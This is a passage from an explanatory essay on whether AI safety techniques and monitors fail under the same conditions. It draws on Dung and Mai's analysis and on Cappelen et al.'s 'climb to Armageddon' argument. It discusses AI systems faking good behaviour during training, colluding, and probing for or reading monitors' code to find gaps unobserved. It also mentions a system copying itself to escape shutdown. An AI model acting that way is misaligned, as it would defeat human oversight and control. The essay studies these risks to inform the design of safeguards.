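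- Representation engineering finds the patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and changes them.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AI systems can do, and a new model learns from the combined result.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.

For each technique, Dung and Mai asked whether seven conditions would create a non-negligible chance of failure. The table gives their verdicts.

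| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
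| Training on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, spoils behaviour generally | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Lessons from alignment training carry over dangerously to new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation share five of the seven failure conditions. They are also the techniques that fit most easily into current training methods. According to the table, every condition that defeats RLHF also defeats the other two, so a developer who already uses RLHF would not cover any of its weaknesses by adding them.

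Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. Under each condition except the last, at least one of them still works, so Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them. But the pair would have little redundancy, because only debate withstands early deception and only representation engineering withstands collusion. If both conditions arose together, both techniques could fail.

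Dung and Mai also recommend that publicly funded projects pursue Scientist AI and iterated amplification, because private companies are unlikely to accept the cost. More generally, they would often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails when the others do. If further work confirms that the leading techniques share most of their weaknesses, they think developers should proceed more cautiously.

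Dung and Mai reached these verdicts by reasoning about published research, not by experiment, and call them exploratory. They count a technique as vulnerable whether it has a small chance of failing or is almost certain to fail. Their table and text disagree in places. For example, they warn in the text that deception and collusion could affect iterated amplification, but the table marks it as vulnerable to neither. The study also leaves out monitoring and governance, so it can't show whether OpenAI's monitors would fail in the same conditions as its alignment training.

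### Ten similar layers against two different ones

Dung and Mai show why independence matters with an example of ten techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time. All ten would fail together once in 10 billion cases if their failures were independent, but they would be no better than one technique if the failures always coincided.

Real layers probably lie somewhere in between. Suppose that in 2 per cent of cases an AI system has learned to hide what it is doing, and each layer then fails with probability 0.9. In the other 98 per cent, each layer fails with probability 0.084, which keeps its overall failure rate at about 10 per cent. If nothing else links the layers, the probability that all n fail is

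0.02 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.98 × 0.084ⁿ.

| Layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the shared condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 0.7% |

Now suppose a developer uses only two layers, one of which fails 10 per cent of the time whether or not hiding occurs. The probability that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. This is better than five layers that share the weakness, and it would take seven such layers to match it.

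Even with this much overlap, a second layer in the example cuts the risk from 10 to 2.3 per cent. Unlike the units in the beta-factor model, which a common cause disables all at once, each layer here still works one time in ten in the worst condition, so the risk keeps falling slowly as layers are added. If each layer worked half the time in that condition, ten layers would bring the risk down to about 0.002 per cent. Imperfect safeguards are therefore worth stacking when their failures only partly overlap, though multiplying their failure rates understates the combined risk.

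These percentages are invented. Dung and Mai knew of no earlier study devoted to which AI safety techniques share failures, so a developer has little basis for estimating the real percentages.

### Random faults and systems that search for weaknesses

Even with a shared condition, the formula treats failure as random. That suits a bit flip caused by a particle, because a particle is no more likely to hit the bit that keeps a safety check running than any similar bit beside it.

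Suppose there are many ways to cause some harm, and three monitors each miss one in a hundred of them, independently of each other. Only one way in a million gets past all three, so a random fault would almost never cause the harm. But an AI system that could try ten million ways unobserved would almost certainly find one that works, and could then use that one every time.

The search becomes much harder if failed attempts set off an alarm and somebody stops the system. The first attempt would then expose the system 999,999 times in a million. Fast detection and a reliable stop switch are therefore more valuable than their own failure rates suggest, because they prevent the system from learning by trial and error. They help less if the system can find the gap without trying anything, for instance by reading the monitors' code.

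In an online debate about using one AI system to oversee another, participants argued over how far ordinary reliability engineering applies to AI. The opening claim was that errors in such an arrangement are not recoverable, because people use the overseer to catch problems they can't spot themselves and so won't notice when it gets something wrong.

One participant replied that the same argument would rule out using one computer to oversee another, which engineers do all the time. The examples included watchdogs, a short, readable program that checks a plan from a program too complicated to understand, and a tiny chip on the power line that can switch off a complex controller. Even a fallible checker makes failure much less likely, and designers can make it more reliable than the system it checks by giving it a narrow task.

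An opponent answered that this reasoning works only if failures are random and mostly independent. Failures are not fully independent even in computer storage, because hard drives from one batch tend to fail together, and rebuilding a failed drive's data puts extra load on the others. A checksum catches random errors but not an intruder who changes the data and recalculates the checksum. The opponent thought advanced AI would resemble the intruder, because it would steer towards outcomes that seemed impossible when engineers multiplied the probabilities of separate failures. Several such systems might even coordinate without communicating.

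Both arguments have merit, and which one matters more depends on the type of overseer. A chip that cuts the power can't be persuaded not to, and it shares no blind spots with a language model, whereas an AI system that reads another's reasoning may share many with the system it checks. A readable program that checks a complicated plan also works only where judging a task is easier than doing it. Dung and Mai list the lack of that advantage as a condition that could defeat four of their seven techniques.

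Bit-level error correction also has the advantage of a known correct value, which is whatever the program stored. A checksum can therefore reveal a random fault in a model's weights. There is no stored copy to compare with an agent's conduct in a situation nobody foresaw.

### Could safety measures make the eventual failure worse?

Some philosophers think that adding safeguards could be dangerous in itself. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, a paper with the subtitle *A Climb to Armageddon?*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so it is kinder to refuse. They argue that AI safety measures may work like the chalk, by postponing the first disaster until AI is more powerful. The argument has four premises:

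1. Certain Failure: a safety failure will occur. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. Getting Worse: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. Comparison: we expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. Common Decency: we shouldn't do something that we expect to make things worse.

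If all four premises are true, developers should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues offer this as a puzzle, and anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject at least one of the premises. The argument doesn't apply to every safety measure. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous later.

If developers can greatly reduce the chance of failure, then Certain Failure, the premise that safety measures are sure to fail eventually, is false. Suppose that without safety measures an AI system is sure to cause an early disaster that kills 10,000 people. With them, the early disaster is avoided, but there is a probability q of a later one that kills a million. The expected number of deaths is then 1,000,000 × q, so the measures save lives on average whenever q is below 1 per cent. If q is 0.1 per cent, they reduce expected deaths from 10,000 to 1,000. If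 q is 100 per cent, as Certain Failure requires, they raise expected deaths to a million.

A low risk each year is not enough to make q small. At a constant 0.1 per cent a year, failure is certain eventually, after 1,000 years on average. If the risk instead starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the chance that no failure ever happens is about 98 per cent. But if the possible damage also doubles each year, the expected harm per year stays almost the same. For expected harm to fall, the risk must shrink faster than the possible damage grows. Cappelen and colleagues call the hope that this will happen "Optimistic Optimism" and give three reasons to doubt it.

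They point out that every safety measure depends on something fallible, such as a programmer, a regulator or a device that cuts the power, and that there is a realistic limit to how reliable each of these can be. But designers can use several devices, like the boiler's two gas valves in series, so the limit on one device limits the whole system only when everything depends on that device or when a single cause can make all the devices fail.

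Their next reason is that safety, unlike destruction, needs precision, just as hitting a bullseye is harder than missing it. Failsafes partly avoid this problem because closing a valve takes no fine control. Switching off an AI system could be equally simple, provided people can manage without it and it hasn't copied itself elsewhere.

The last safeguard considered is using AI's growing abilities to improve safety. Even if safety measures kept up with the dangers on average, they would sometimes fall behind by chance, and even a brief lapse could cause a disaster. This worry is the hardest to dismiss, since OpenAI already plans to rely on models to defend against other models.

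OpenAI's recent conduct also bears on the Comparison premise. The company reports that its new safety requirements slow its releases, and the pauses of August and September 2026 delayed training, whereas chalk doesn't slow a climber down. But OpenAI adds that the requirements give it more confidence to move forward, which is how Cappelen and colleagues expect safety measures to lead to more powerful systems. Nobody can tell yet whether the delays or the added confidence will have the larger effect.

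The three philosophers accept that their argument is weaker against measures that both prevent failures and limit the damage. If the rock face had handles, the climber would be less likely to fall, and she could grab one on the way down. A stop switch for AI belongs in this group only if it still works on the more powerful systems it helps developers build.
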